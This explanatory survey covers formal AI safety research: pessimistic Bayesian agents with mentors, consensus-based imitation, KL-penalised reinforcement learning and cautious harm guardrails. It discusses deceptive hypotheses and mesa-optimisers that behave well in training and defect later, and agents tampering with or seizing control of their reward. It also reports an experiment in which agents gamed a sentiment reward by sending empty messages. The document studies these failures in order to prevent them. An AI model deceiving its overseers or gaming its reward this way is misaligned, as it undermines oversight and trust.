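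The theorem also assumes that the agent's class contains every world model computable within some limit on time and memory. The limit must allow enough of both to check at each step whether E has happened. If the class is all models computable in polynomial time, this assumption holds for any event that a program can recognise in polynomial time.

The proof constructs a model, μ_E, that behaves identically to the true world, μ, until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. This model is false, but it is in the model class.

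- As long as E has not happened, μ and μ_E give every observation the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged.
- By the floor described in the background section, the weight of μ never drops below δ times its prior, with probability at least 1 − δ. The same then holds for μ_E until E happens.
- If 1 − β is smaller than δ times the prior of μ_E, the copy therefore stays in the plausible set.
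- A policy whose next action causes E earns nothing in μ_E, so its pessimistic value is 0. If some other policy has a positive pessimistic value, the agent prefers it. If none has, Y is 0 and the agent calls the mentor.

The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is therefore at most

(1 − β) ÷ (prior of μ_E).

Designers never have to write μ_E down, because a large enough class includes a copy of this kind for every event it can recognise.

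Cohen and Hutter draw two corollaries. First, if a program within the limits can check whether the mentor would ever take a given action, then the probability that the agent ever takes an action the mentor would never take approaches 0 as β approaches 1. Second, with the same probability as in the main theorem, causing an unprecedented event is not useful to the agent for getting reward, because a plausible model predicts zero reward afterward. If taking control of a country's power grid is such an event, the agent has no reason to attempt it.

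The same veto offers an informal answer to reward tampering, which BoMAI handled with a room and a penalty on memory. Suppose that in one plausible model, reward depends on which keys somebody presses, and in another, it depends on how satisfied the operators are. Seizing the keyboard has a very high value in the first model and a very low value in the second, so its pessimistic value is low. This works only if both models are in the plausible set, and Cohen and Hutter do not claim to have settled the matter. In his forum post, Cohen guessed that preventing tampering requires a much lower β than the theorem requires for preventing a catastrophe.

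### How close to 1 must β be?

If μ_E has a prior of 0.01 and the designer accepts a 10% chance of failure, β must be 0.999. For a rich class of programs, β must be much closer to 1. Suppose the true world is a 100-bit program and describing E takes 20 more bits. The prior of μ_E is then about 10^−36, and accepting a 1% chance of failure requires a β with 38 nines after the decimal point.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the prior of the true world matters less than it seems to. The mentor could choose all the actions for a long time at the start, and the agent would then begin with a posterior that already favours the truth. This helps, but the mentor's period doesn't change the ratio between μ_E and μ, which is about one in a million in this example. Even if the true world had nearly all the remaining weight, β would still need about eight nines after the decimal point.

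The guarantee also covers one event at a time. For any fixed β, it protects against events that are simple enough and gives no useful bound for more complicated ones. Cohen argued on the forum that designers need only an upper limit on the computational complexity of the bad outcome. Such a limit ensures that some β works, but to choose that β, designers also need to know how small the prior of μ_E might be. The prior can be very small even when the event is quick to check, because describing the event may take a very long program.

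A related difficulty is that an action may set off a disaster that arrives years later. Cohen's answer was that "taking an action that will eventually cause E with at least a given probability" is itself an event that happens at the moment of the action. The theorem applies to this event, but recognising it requires forecasting the future, which may take a richer class of models than recognising E.

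### Would such an agent ever do anything?

The class contains models that predict disaster after harmless events as well as harmful ones. A first successful treatment for a disease is unprecedented, just as a first catastrophe is, so the theorem applies to both. Cohen conceded that he did not know how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe, and that it might never become much better than a human. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the work in a comment under the post, raised the same doubt about any method that tries to rule out all catastrophes without knowing what people value. Cohen and Hutter also cite 2003 experiments in which Chris Gaskett found that planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

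Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually matches the mentor at any β below 1, but their argument that it could exceed the mentor is informal. They suggest, hesitantly, that people very often fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real given what those people have seen. An agent with β = 0.99 could exploit those patterns. That seems plausible, but the safety theorem may need a β with eight nines or more, and far fewer unexploited patterns are that certain. So the evidence that the agent is useful concerns much lower values of β than the evidence that it is safe.

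Some later theory tries to guarantee both safety and a timetable by assuming more. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also rejects algorithms that learn by trying every behaviour, and proposes agents that recognise when they are uncertain and ask a mentor. Related theorems don't need a prior over world models. They assume that an action which is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones, and that the mentor's policy belongs to a sufficiently simple class. Under these assumptions, the rate at which the agent asks for help and its shortfall in performance relative to the mentor both tend to zero as the time horizon grows. Without some such limit on the complexity of the policy class, any algorithm provably either keeps asking or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

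### What the mentor does, and has done

The theorem makes an exception for actions that the mentor chooses, so the agent is only as safe as the mentor. Cohen and Hutter argue that relying on a mentor is better than relying on a supervisor who watches and intervenes. A supervisor may not recognise a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, but a competent person is unlikely to stumble into that sequence while doing the job.

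However, the agent may hand over in a situation that the mentor would never have reached alone. Another of the paper's theorems shows how. The mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns a reward of 1 while tails earns 0.5. Cohen and Hutter prove that, whatever β is, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half. An observer who tests for a slight bias will eventually be 99% sure that the choices are not fair tosses, which would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice.

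A simple program can check whether the observer has become certain. So with β close enough to 1, the agent very probably does not take the action that makes the observer certain. The event is still sure to happen, so the mentor causes it instead, with an ordinary toss, after the agent's choices have helped bring the count close to the threshold. This is harmless with coins, but if the event were a reactor failure, the mentor would have to be trustworthy in situations that the agent had created.

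The agent is also of limited help in some emergencies. If only an unprecedented action can stop a fire, the agent will very probably not take it. It can call the mentor, and is more likely to do so when Y is low. But with Z uniform between 0 and 2, the probability of calling at any one step is at most one half unless Y is exactly 0.

The theorem does not cover kinds of harm that have already happened. Once an engineer has spilled a chemical, the copy that predicted zero reward after any spill is refuted and no longer counts as plausible. If the spill lowered the reward, the plausible models now predict that, and the agent avoids spills through ordinary learning. If nobody noticed the spill and the reward stayed high, the agent has learned no reason to avoid another. A spill ten times larger would still be unprecedented, but it is a more specific event, so avoiding it probably requires a longer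 description and a higher β.

### The cost of planning over many models

Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that closely approximates the agent, but it is practical only for very simple model classes. The algorithm lists every possible future up to a horizon, which is 44 steps when γ = 0.9 and the tolerance is 0.01. Even with two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are more than 10^39 such futures, and the algorithm has to compare the plausible models at every step of each one.

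Finding the plausible set also takes a lot of computation, and more data make the search longer. The algorithm examines hypotheses in order of prior weight and can stop only when the remaining ones could not change the set. After 100 observations as unpredictable as coin tosses, the likelihood multiplies even the true hypothesis's prior weight by only about 10^−30. An unexamined hypothesis might have predicted every observation perfectly and kept its full prior weight, so the search must continue until the total prior weight of the unexamined hypotheses is tiny compared with the true hypothesis's reduced weight.

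Cohen suggested on the forum a substitute that needs less computation. An adversary would search for a simple world model that fits the past but makes the agent's plan look bad. Engineers could train neural networks to act as the agent and the adversary. The theorem would apply to this version only if the adversary reliably found μ_E, or a model that made the plan look as bad, each time the agent was about to cause E. Cohen said one of his main reasons for doubting the approach was that there might be no approximation that preserves the safety results.

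### Tests

In 2021, Jamie Bernardi, David Reber, Magdalena Wache, Peter Barnett and Max Clarke built a simplified version at AI Safety Camp, a programme for volunteer research teams. Cohen advised them. As they explain in *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*, they replaced the posterior over world models with a distribution over Q-values, estimates of the long-run reward from taking an action in a given state. The agent ranks actions by a low quantile of that distribution, below the median, instead of by the average.

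The team tested the agent in a small grid world with random rewards and movements, and cliffs around the edge. Stepping off a cliff meant zero reward forever. The mentor moved at random but safely. The agent stopped calling the mentor, earned more than the mentor did, and never fell off. The write-up describes these results in words, without giving rates or the number of runs.

This shows that a working program can behave as the theorems describe, but it is weak evidence about the theorems themselves. A random mentor is easy to beat, and the cliffs give the same zero reward that the theory uses for disaster. A quantile also works differently from a minimum over models. The 5% quantile does not reflect a fall that only 1% of the distribution predicts, just as a controller with β = 0.95 excludes theory C.

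The team's code repository, *Pessimistic Agents*, lists the table-based version as finished and a version for continuous environments as in progress. It lists both the faithful Bayesian agent and an attempt to add pessimism to a neural-network learner as on hold.

In his doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, Cohen (2023) identified good and efficient uncertainty estimates as the missing component. He developed a faster form of Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. Its running time grows slightly faster than linearly with the amount of data, while the standard method's grows with the cube of that amount. It clearly outperformed other fast methods on regression benchmarks. Regression is much easier than keeping a posterior over whole worlds, so the method supplies only part of what the agent needs.

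Researchers have tested parts of the idea with neural networks in other designs. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which agents often learn the wrong goal. They compared several rules for when an agent should ask a supervisor for help, and found that performance consistently improved when agents asked. *Learning to be Cautious* comes closer to worst-case planning. Its algorithm trains an ensemble of networks to represent uncertainty about the reward, then computes a policy that is robust to it. The policies were cautious in every task without task-specific safety tuning. However, the ensemble represents uncertainty only about rewards, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent is also uncertain about how the world works.

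## 2021–2025: imitating a person with a posterior, and the dispute over deceptive hypotheses

The pessimistic agent of 2020 judges each plan by how well it would do in the worst plausible world, but it still maximises a reward. Imitation learning uses no reward. The system learns to predict what a trusted person, the demonstrator, would do, and then does it. If the predictions are good enough, the system should be about as safe as the person.

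One wrong action can lead an imitator into a situation the demonstrator never faced, where its predictions are likely to be worse. Earlier proofs assumed that the world restarts at regular intervals, which limits how long a mistake can affect what follows. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues instead have the imitator act for a single lifetime with no restarts. It can hand any decision to the demonstrator, who therefore also serves as its mentor.

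### Acting only where the models agree

Like the 2020 agent, the imitator keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator and updates it only when the demonstrator acts. Each model gives a probability to every action in every situation. At each step the imitator does the following:

1. It ranks the models by posterior weight. A model enters the plausible set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it.
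2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the set gives to that action.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability.
4. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose the demonstrator is the engineer at the chemical plant, and the plausible set contains three models with equal weights.

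| | A: keep the valve shut | B: open it slightly | C: open it fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Lowest | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |

The imitator keeps the valve shut with probability 0.6, opens it slightly with probability 0.1 and never opens it fully. It asks the engineer with the remaining probability of 0.3. An imitator that followed the average would open the valve fully with probability 0.1, even if model 1 is correct and the engineer would never do it.

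If the correct model is in the set, the imitator can't choose an action more often than the demonstrator would, because it gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. When the imitator asks the demonstrator to decide, the demonstrator's choices add a little to each action's total probability. If model 1 is correct, the valve opens slightly with probability 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.16, compared with 0.2 if the engineer makes every decision. In general, if the imitator asks with probability θ, no action becomes more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in charge.

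The correct model probably stays in the set because its posterior weight is unlikely ever to fall very low. Weights sum to at most 1, so any model with a weight of α or more qualifies. The probability that the correct model ever drops out is therefore at most α divided by its prior weight.

### How often it asks

An imitator that always asked would be perfectly safe and useless, so Cohen and colleagues also need a limit on the asking. They prove that the expected sum of θ³ over the imitator's whole life is at most

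(number of actions) × (24 ÷ prior of the true model + 12) ÷ α³.

If the imitator saw the demonstrator act at every step, every model with a substantial share of the weight would have to become accurate, and the sum of θ² would be finite. But it sees the demonstrator act only with probability θ, which adds a third factor of θ to each term. As with BoMAI, the imitator may keep asking forever, at a falling rate.

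With three actions, a prior of 0.05 on the true model and α = 0.005, the bound is about 12 billion, which allows some 94 billion steps on which the imitator asks with probability at least 1/2. Because α has to be smaller than the prior, the bound grows with at least the fourth power of 1/prior. Cohen and colleagues call this disappointing and don't know whether a better rate is possible. They suggest starting with a long run of the demonstrator's decisions, which would quickly raise the weight of the true model if many of the other models made different predictions.

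In their toy example, the imitator asks for help far less often than the bound allows. It imitates a travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients by specifying four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3^12, or 531,441, possible models of the agent. A client quits once the evidence favours some other set of probabilities over the client's own by more than 100 to 1. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, with α = 10^−14, the imitator asked about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. Clients need a restaurant on three steps in eight, and the imitator asked on about 4% of those steps. If the models start with equal weights, the theorem's bound for this example is above 10^50.

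The example shows that the method can be practical when the posterior is easy to compute. Here it is very easy, because each of the half-million models is a combination of twelve independent features with three options each. The true model is also in the class by construction.

### Events that are rare under the demonstrator

Small errors at each step can still compound into a very different course of events. If θ is 0.1 for 100 steps, an event that needs 100 particular actions in a row could become up to 1.1^100 (nearly 14,000) times as likely as under the demonstrator.

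Cohen and colleagues therefore prove a theorem about whole sequences of events. It requires that the world and the demonstrator respond in the same way whoever chose the earlier actions. Let B be a bad event within the first t steps, let P be its probability if the demonstrator makes every decision, and let s be the bound on the sum of θ³. As P approaches 0, so does the probability that B happens under the imitator while the true model stays in the plausible set. For very small P, that probability is at most roughly

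t² × s ÷ (ln(1/P))³.

The logarithm makes this guarantee weak for events that are merely unlikely. With the numbers above and t = 1,000, the theorem guarantees a risk below 1% only if P is smaller than about 10^−459,000. The guarantee is much more useful for actions the demonstrator would never take. As long as the true model is in the set, the imitator never takes an action to which that model gives zero probability, because the lowest probability in the set is then also zero.

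### Deceptive hypotheses

Inner alignment is the problem of making sure that training doesn't produce a system that has its own goals or contains a component with its own goals (a mesa-optimiser). *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) described most work on the problem as informal or semi-formal. Earlier that year, Cohen had offered the imitator as a formal answer in the forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*.

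In a Bayesian system, the problem takes the form of a deceptive hypothesis, also called malign or treacherous. Such a hypothesis predicts the demonstrator well until some chosen moment, then predicts an action that serves another purpose. Before that moment it may be as accurate as the true hypothesis, so Bayes' rule would not reduce its weight relative to the true one.

Suppose model 1 is correct, and a deceptive model has matched it exactly until today, when the deceptive model gives a probability of 1 to opening the valve fully. An imitator that uses only its most probable model opens the valve fully if that model is the deceptive one. An imitator that averages its models does so with a probability equal to the deceptive model's weight. For the consensus imitator, the lowest probability across the models is zero for all three actions, so it asks the engineer. The engineer leaves the valve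 shut. The deceptive model gave that choice a probability of zero, so it loses all its weight.

Consensus blocks a deceptive hypothesis whenever the true one is also in the plausible set, regardless of how many deceptive hypotheses there are or how much posterior weight they have. Nobody has to identify which hypotheses are deceptive.

A subtler deceptive model might give the dangerous action a probability of 0.01 and scale the others down by 1%. The imitator would ask the person on 1% of steps, and each ordinary answer would reduce the deceptive model's weight by 1% relative to the true one. About 100 queries, spread over 10,000 steps, would cut that relative weight to a little over a third of its initial value. The imitator would still never take the dangerous action itself, but it would keep asking for a long time.

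Cohen also argued that realizability is easier to satisfy for an imitator than for an agent that models the world it is part of. The hypothesis class only has to contain a model of the demonstrator, and the imitator can be a larger computation than the demonstrator.

### The price of consensus

In the discussion under Cohen's post, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepted the basic idea but doubted that the number of queries would be practical. He described a class of N deterministic models, one of which is correct, and a set of N decisions. On one decision, every wrong model outputs the same catastrophic action, and only the correct model differs. On each of the other decisions, one wrong model differs and the rest output the right action. The imitator can't determine whether the model that differs is the correct one, so it has to make a query on all N decisions.

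The number of queries can therefore grow in proportion to 1/p, where p is the prior probability of the true model. Christiano thought p was probably below 2^(−10^14) for a model of a person, which would make the number of queries absurdly large. Cohen agreed with the conclusion and added that the bound he had proved was even worse.

However, Cohen considered the case "pretty preposterous" as a description of real data. Most wrong models, he argued, are wrong in ordinary ways. If the first observation is a paragraph of text, at least half of the models that started with more weight than the true model would have predicted a different paragraph. Each observation removes a large fraction of the rivals, so 2^100 equally weighted wrong models could disappear after about 100 observations. Only deceptive models, which predict correctly until their chosen moments, would have to be eliminated one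 at a time. On this view, the important quantity is the deceptive models' total prior weight relative to the true model's.

Another commenter used this idea to sketch an algorithm for the case of two actions and deterministic models. It assumes the designer knows a lower limit w on the true model's prior and an upper limit m on the total prior of all deceptive models. The imitator starts by discarding every model with a prior below w. At each step, it adds up the prior weight of the remaining models that predict each action. It acts if all the remaining models agree, or if one action's weight exceeds the other's by more than m, since the deceptive models together could not have produced such a lead. Otherwise it asks for help.

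While the surviving weight is well above m, the two sides have nearly equal weight whenever the imitator asks, so each answer removes about half of the total. After that, each answer removes at least one model with weight at least w, so the total number of queries is roughly log₂(1/m) + m/w. With m = 0.01 and w = 0.0001, that is about 107 queries, while Christiano's case could require 10,000.

Christiano agreed that this settled the number of queries for deterministic people. For people who act with some randomness, he expected the number to grow with the square of m/w, because deceptive models could shift probabilities only slightly. He then raised three further problems:

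- He gave a significant probability to m/w being 2^100 or more.
- Searching for a neural network is like searching for the single most probable hypothesis, and efficient systems will probably run one hypothesis most of the time. Running m/w of them would multiply the cost of every decision by m/w.
- Many safe systems might stop to ask at the same moment, and it might not be safe for all of them to wait.

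The second problem applies directly to trained networks. The other commenter replied that efficient systems could probably consider several plausible hypotheses, and pointed out that a deceptive hypothesis is an efficient algorithm that considers two possibilities. The commenter suggested training a varied population of networks, or training a second network to make the opposite prediction and checking whether that network took longer to fit the data or needed larger parameters. When Christiano asked whether anybody knew how to write an algorithm that would find all the relevant hypotheses, the commenter had many ideas but was "nowhere near the solution".

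Christiano's case is an example of what could go wrong, and nobody in the thread had evidence about how much prior weight deceptive hypotheses have. The theorem holds for any value of m/w, but if m/w were 2^100, nobody could run the imitator.

### Why staying close to an average is not enough

Developers of language models usually train a base model to imitate people by predicting human text, then use reinforcement learning to adjust it to earn more reward. They add a penalty for moving too far from the base model, which is meant to keep the trained agent from doing anything that people would be very unlikely to do.

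The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the agent to the base model. This is the average, over the agent's own behaviour, of the logarithm of how many times more likely that behaviour is under the agent than under the base model. If the agent always does something that the base model would do with probability p, the divergence is ln(1/p) nats. A total budget of 10 nats therefore lets the agent always do something that the base model does about once in 22,000 times, and a budget of 20 nats lets it always do something that the base model does about once in 485 million times.

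Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this penalty is unreliable when the base model is a Bayesian imitator that averages. In the valve example, the averaging imitator opens the valve fully with probability 0.1, so an agent that always opens it fully has a divergence of only 2.3 nats from the imitator. If the engineer would never open it fully, the agent's divergence from the engineer is infinite. Training ensures that an imitator gives a reasonable probability to what the demonstrator does, but the imitator may also give a reasonable probability to actions the demonstrator would never take.

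Their main theorem covers an agent that encounters an unprecedented event E. The proof takes each model of the demonstrator and constructs a copy that behaves identically until E happens, then switches to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. The extra code describes the event, the reward, a search for a good policy and a number the search needs. If this code takes Δ bits, each copy has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original under the universal prior. Data from before E cannot change that ratio, as with the false copy in the 2020 theorem about pessimism.

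After E, the average therefore gives the near-optimal policy a weight of at least 2^−Δ. The agent can follow that policy for the rest of its life with a total KL divergence from the average of at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats. If Δ is 25, the limit is about 17 nats, whatever the demonstrator would have done. Cohen and colleagues consider this dangerous because the policy that earns the most reward might be to seize control of the reward.

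In the 2020 theorem, the copy made the agent safer because it could veto a plan. Averaging removes that veto, so here the copies give the optimiser something to amplify.

More training data hardly helps. As the data covers more events, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions that even enormous datasets don't contain.

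The problem is worse if developers replace the KL divergence with a simpler measure of distance, such as the total probability that the agent moves from some actions to others. Under a limit on this total, an agent could give a 1% chance to a plan the trusted person would never follow by moving only 0.01 of probability. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the agent raises the probability only of actions that maximise the reward, even if the imitation is perfect. A limit on the KL divergence at least rules out any action to which the base model gives zero probability.

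### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with the base version of the open language model Mixtral-8x7B, which had not been trained with reinforcement learning. The agent played a teacher in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. A separate model scored the sentiment of each reply from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as a reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens, the pieces of words that language models produce.

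The usual method penalizes the agent by a fixed amount for each unit of divergence. Cohen and colleagues couldn't find a penalty that worked, because a low one didn't restrain the agent once it had found a high-reward strategy, and a high one kept it from learning anything. They instead built a network whose total divergence from Mixtral could not exceed a set limit for the episode. They trained three agents with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

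The agents learned to send empty messages. An empty message from the teacher tends to produce an empty reply from the student, which the sentiment model scores as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The agents used much of their budget on the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further empty messages, so sending them used almost none of the budget. With a budget of 20 nats, an agent could also switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies and therefore more rewards. With 10 nats, it was only moderately successful at keeping the conversation empty.

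GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts. The percentages show how often it preferred each side.

| Question | 20 nats against base | 10 nats against base | 20 nats against 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which teacher is better? | 11.3 to 88.7 | 15.3 to 84.7 | 17.7 to 82.3 |
| Which is more complex or unpredictable? | 4.0 to 96.0 | 29.0 to 71.0 | 14.3 to 85.7 |

In longer episodes with the same total budget, empty messages were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence over a conversation rather than the average per token, which falls as the conversation gets longer.

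In "RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do", Cohen et al. doubt that even one in 22,000 (about e⁻¹⁰) conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly gives no reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent that was allowed to diverge from Mixtral by 10 nats diverges by more than that from the people whose text Mixtral learned to predict. This is plausible, but they did not measure it.

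The experiment supports one step of the argument, that an optimiser can, with little penalty, push a predictive model into simple behaviour that people would rarely show. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether reward-maximising policies are simple. It also doesn't show why the penalty for silence is so small with Mixtral. A careful Bayesian would assign some probability to a silent teacher because it could not rule one out, but an ordinary language model may just tend to continue any repetition. In both cases, a developer relying on the penalty would find that it does little to discourage silence.

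### A base model that takes the minimum

Cohen and colleagues propose using the consensus imitator as the base model. If the true model is in the plausible set, the lowest probability that any model in the set gives an action is never higher than the demonstrator's own. An agent's divergence from the consensus imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so any upper limit on the first also applies to the second.

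In the valve example, always keeping the valve shut diverges from the consensus imitator by ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats, and from the engineer by 0.22 nats if model 1 is correct. Always opening the valve fully diverges from the average by 2.3 nats. No finite budget allows it when divergence is measured from the consensus, because the lowest probability the models give it is zero.

The disadvantage is that if the plausible models disagree completely, the lowest probability they assign to each action is zero, so the agent has to stop and ask. Cohen and colleagues also expect any such constraint to limit how far the agent can surpass people. They describe their proposal as a route to "decently-superhuman performance" without catastrophe, not to the best possible performance.

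They have not run experiments with this version, because nobody knows how to approximate the consensus imitator with a reasonable amount of computation. An ensemble of separately trained networks might stand in for the plausible set, but they are reluctant to endorse using one where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it includes all the relevant kinds of hypothesis. If every network in an ensemble gives opening the valve fully a probability of 0.1, the minimum is also 0.1, so taking the minimum provides no protection.

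### Is an imitator safe without the extra machinery?

If nobody can build the consensus imitator, the alternative is an ordinary imitator. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that an advanced imitator of people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be imitating people very badly, and training pushes towards good imitation.

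They then answer six arguments to the contrary, two of which concern deceptive hypotheses. In one of these, from 2016, Christiano argues that a very good predictor might find it plausible that intelligent beings in another universe are producing the data, in the hope that the predictor is simulating them. These beings would reproduce human behaviour accurately, then insert a well-timed "mistake" that served their interests. The hypothesis might have a high prior because such beings would concentrate on important moments, so it could take less information to specify where in the world the data come from.

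Cohen and Hutter reply that a simpler hypothesis makes the same saving. The predictor can assume that the data come from an important world, without also assuming beings who choose that world and broadcast data from it. This reply works if "important" has a short description that doesn't mention anyone to whom the world is important, but they don't show that it does. In the 2021 discussion, the commenter who sketched the algorithm first doubted that a simulation hypothesis could compress the data better than the truth, but then conceded that it could do so by explaining why the predictor was in a position worth attacking.

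The other argument, which Cohen and Hutter adapt from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, concerns neural networks directly. A network might come to contain an agent that imitates people well during training so that the optimiser leaves it unchanged, and then pursues its own goal after deployment. Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt this:

- The agent would need to believe that it runs on a computer in a lasting world and that its outputs affect its own later parameters. Nothing in the task of predicting a person requires these beliefs. An agent that modelled only the current computation would predict just as well.
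- Some part of the network has to work out what a person would do. During training, the hidden agent's only useful job is to approve that answer, which a constant could do equally well. The optimiser would therefore tend to put the agent's parameters to better use, and the agent would degrade.

They admit that the second reason depends on the network's architecture and is "not a knockdown argument". It is also a prediction about what optimisers do, and they offer no experiment to support it.

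The remaining arguments have less to do with the posterior. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a predictor needs a component to direct its attention, and that this component might seize resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter answer that the component would have no reason to model effects outside the computation. In 2023, Yudkowsky argued that anything able to simulate a person's planning contains the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter answer that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. Gwern Branwen imagined an imitator that continues a story about an AI taking over the world, and they reply that a human author couldn't write a plan that would work.

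David Krueger argued in 2019 that "achieve this goal optimally" may be a simpler description of some human actions than "achieve it as a person would". Cohen and Hutter object that a model that predicts human behaviour in most situations and optimal behaviour in a few would be "curiously cumbersome". However, the 2024 theorem uses almost exactly this kind of model and shows that it is not very cumbersome.

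The two papers are compatible because they concern different uses of the same imitator. If the copy needs 25 extra bits, it might have about one 34-millionth of the original's weight. An imitator that samples from the average would then be very unlikely to follow the copy, but an optimiser with a budget of 20 nats could follow it every time.

The main argument also has a gap, because there is no data on what a person with total control over humanity would do. Nobody has had that power, and some people might well use it to dominate others. Cohen and Hutter's case is stronger against extinction than against tyranny. It is also stronger against an imitator taking control than against one that already has it, because even the first steps towards taking control would look unlike anything in the data.

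A good imitator of people may also not be capable enough for what developers want. People keep learning for months while they work on a problem, but a network with fixed parameters does not learn that way. Developers who add further training to compensate no longer have a pure imitator. Cohen and Hutter restrict their conclusion accordingly and call for limits on AI systems trained to plan over long periods. The 2024 paper describes all leading language models of the time as reinforcement learners held close to an imitator, so the argument that imitation is safe doesn't cover them.

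## 2024–2025: bounding harm by the most cautious plausible theory

The pessimistic agent and the consensus imitator use their plausible sets to choose their own actions. A plausible set can also serve as a guardrail that checks actions proposed by another system. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), Yoshua Bengio suggested rejecting an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that it would cause major harm. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, this rule can't approve an action that the true hypothesis predicts would cause major harm.

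Bengio objects that ordinary training tends to settle on one explanation of the data when many would fit. More data doesn't always solve this, because two causal models can make the same predictions about everything an observer sees but different predictions about what happens when somebody intervenes. In the talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, he illustrated this with a robot in front of two doors. Under one theory, people die if the robot goes left, and it gets cake if it goes right. Under the other, it gets cake on the left and nothing happens on the right. If the theories are equally likely, a robot that acts on one chosen at random kills people with probability 1/4, the chance that the first theory is true and it picks the second. A robot that considers both theories goes right, because neither predicts deaths there.

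To make the rule precise, Bengio proposed searching for a hypothesis whose posterior weight, multiplied by its predicted probability of harm, exceeds a threshold. For the valve in the chemical plant, these products are 0.0009 for theory A (empty pipe), 0.0018 for theory B (sound seal) and 0.0090 for theory C (cracked seal). Each is smaller than their sum, the mixture's 0.0117, so at the same threshold this search is more permissive than a guardrail that averages the theories. To be more cautious, the search needs a threshold far below the risk the designer would accept.

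Bengio's broader aim is a system that becomes safer as it gets more computing power. A more powerful reward maximiser is more likely to find the gaps between what people want and what they asked for, whereas more computation should bring a Bayesian guardrail closer to the exact posterior. Bengio points out in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024) that this convergence doesn't require unlimited data. But even the exact posterior may give the true theory little weight, and no amount of computation can separate theories that fit the data equally well. A guarantee therefore has to hold even when the true theory has little weight.

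Bengio and colleagues released theorems of this kind in August 2024 and published the revised paper in 2025 at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). In their framework, harm can be any event that either happens or doesn't, and each theory gives it a probability in each context. Developers need some process that produces information about harm, but they don't have to write down a safety rule. The paper leaves that process to future work. The guardrail checks each action just before the agent takes it, because nobody can test a system on every possible input in advance.

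### When observations are independent

The easier case is the one where each observation is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. A developer could approximate this by running a fixed policy many times and sampling from the records at random. For each proposed action, the guardrail finds the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability, and uses that theory's harm probability as its estimate. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough observations, the estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The proof has three steps:

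1. By a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949, the weight of the true theory tends to 1. From some point on, it outweighs every rival.
2. The selected theory has the largest product, so its weight times its harm probability is at least the true theory's weight times the true harm probability.
3. If the selected theory is a rival, it has less weight than the true theory. Its product can be as large only if its harm probability is higher.

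The theorem does not specify when this happens. Suppose theory C is true and the gauge, which should show pressure, sticks at zero three times in a row. If the readings are independent, the probability of this is one in a thousand. Theory A then has a weight of about 0.9986 and theory C about 0.00014. Multiplying each weight by the risk under that theory gives about 0.0010 for A and 0.00012 for C, so the guardrail selects theory A and estimates the risk at 0.001, when the true probability is 0.90. Later readings will correct the estimate, but the valve may already be open by then.

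The correction takes longer the more closely the rivals resemble the truth. The gauge shows pressure 90% of the time under theory C and 10% of the time under theory A, so A typically loses a factor of ten in weight relative to C every one or two readings. A rival that predicts pressure 89% of the time takes about 4,400 readings to lose the same factor, and an infinite class can contain even closer rivals. Bengio and colleagues note that further assumptions about the class would give a rate of convergence, but they don't derive one.

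The theorem also requires the theories to make different predictions about the observations. Theories B and C break this condition in the plant, because they agree on the probability of every gauge reading and differ only about what happens when the valve opens. With the priors used so far, theory C would still have the larger product once the gauge had ruled out theory A. But if the prior had given theory B 99 times the weight of theory C, the final products would be 0.0198 for B and 0.009 for C. The guardrail would then estimate the risk at 0.02, however many more readings it took.

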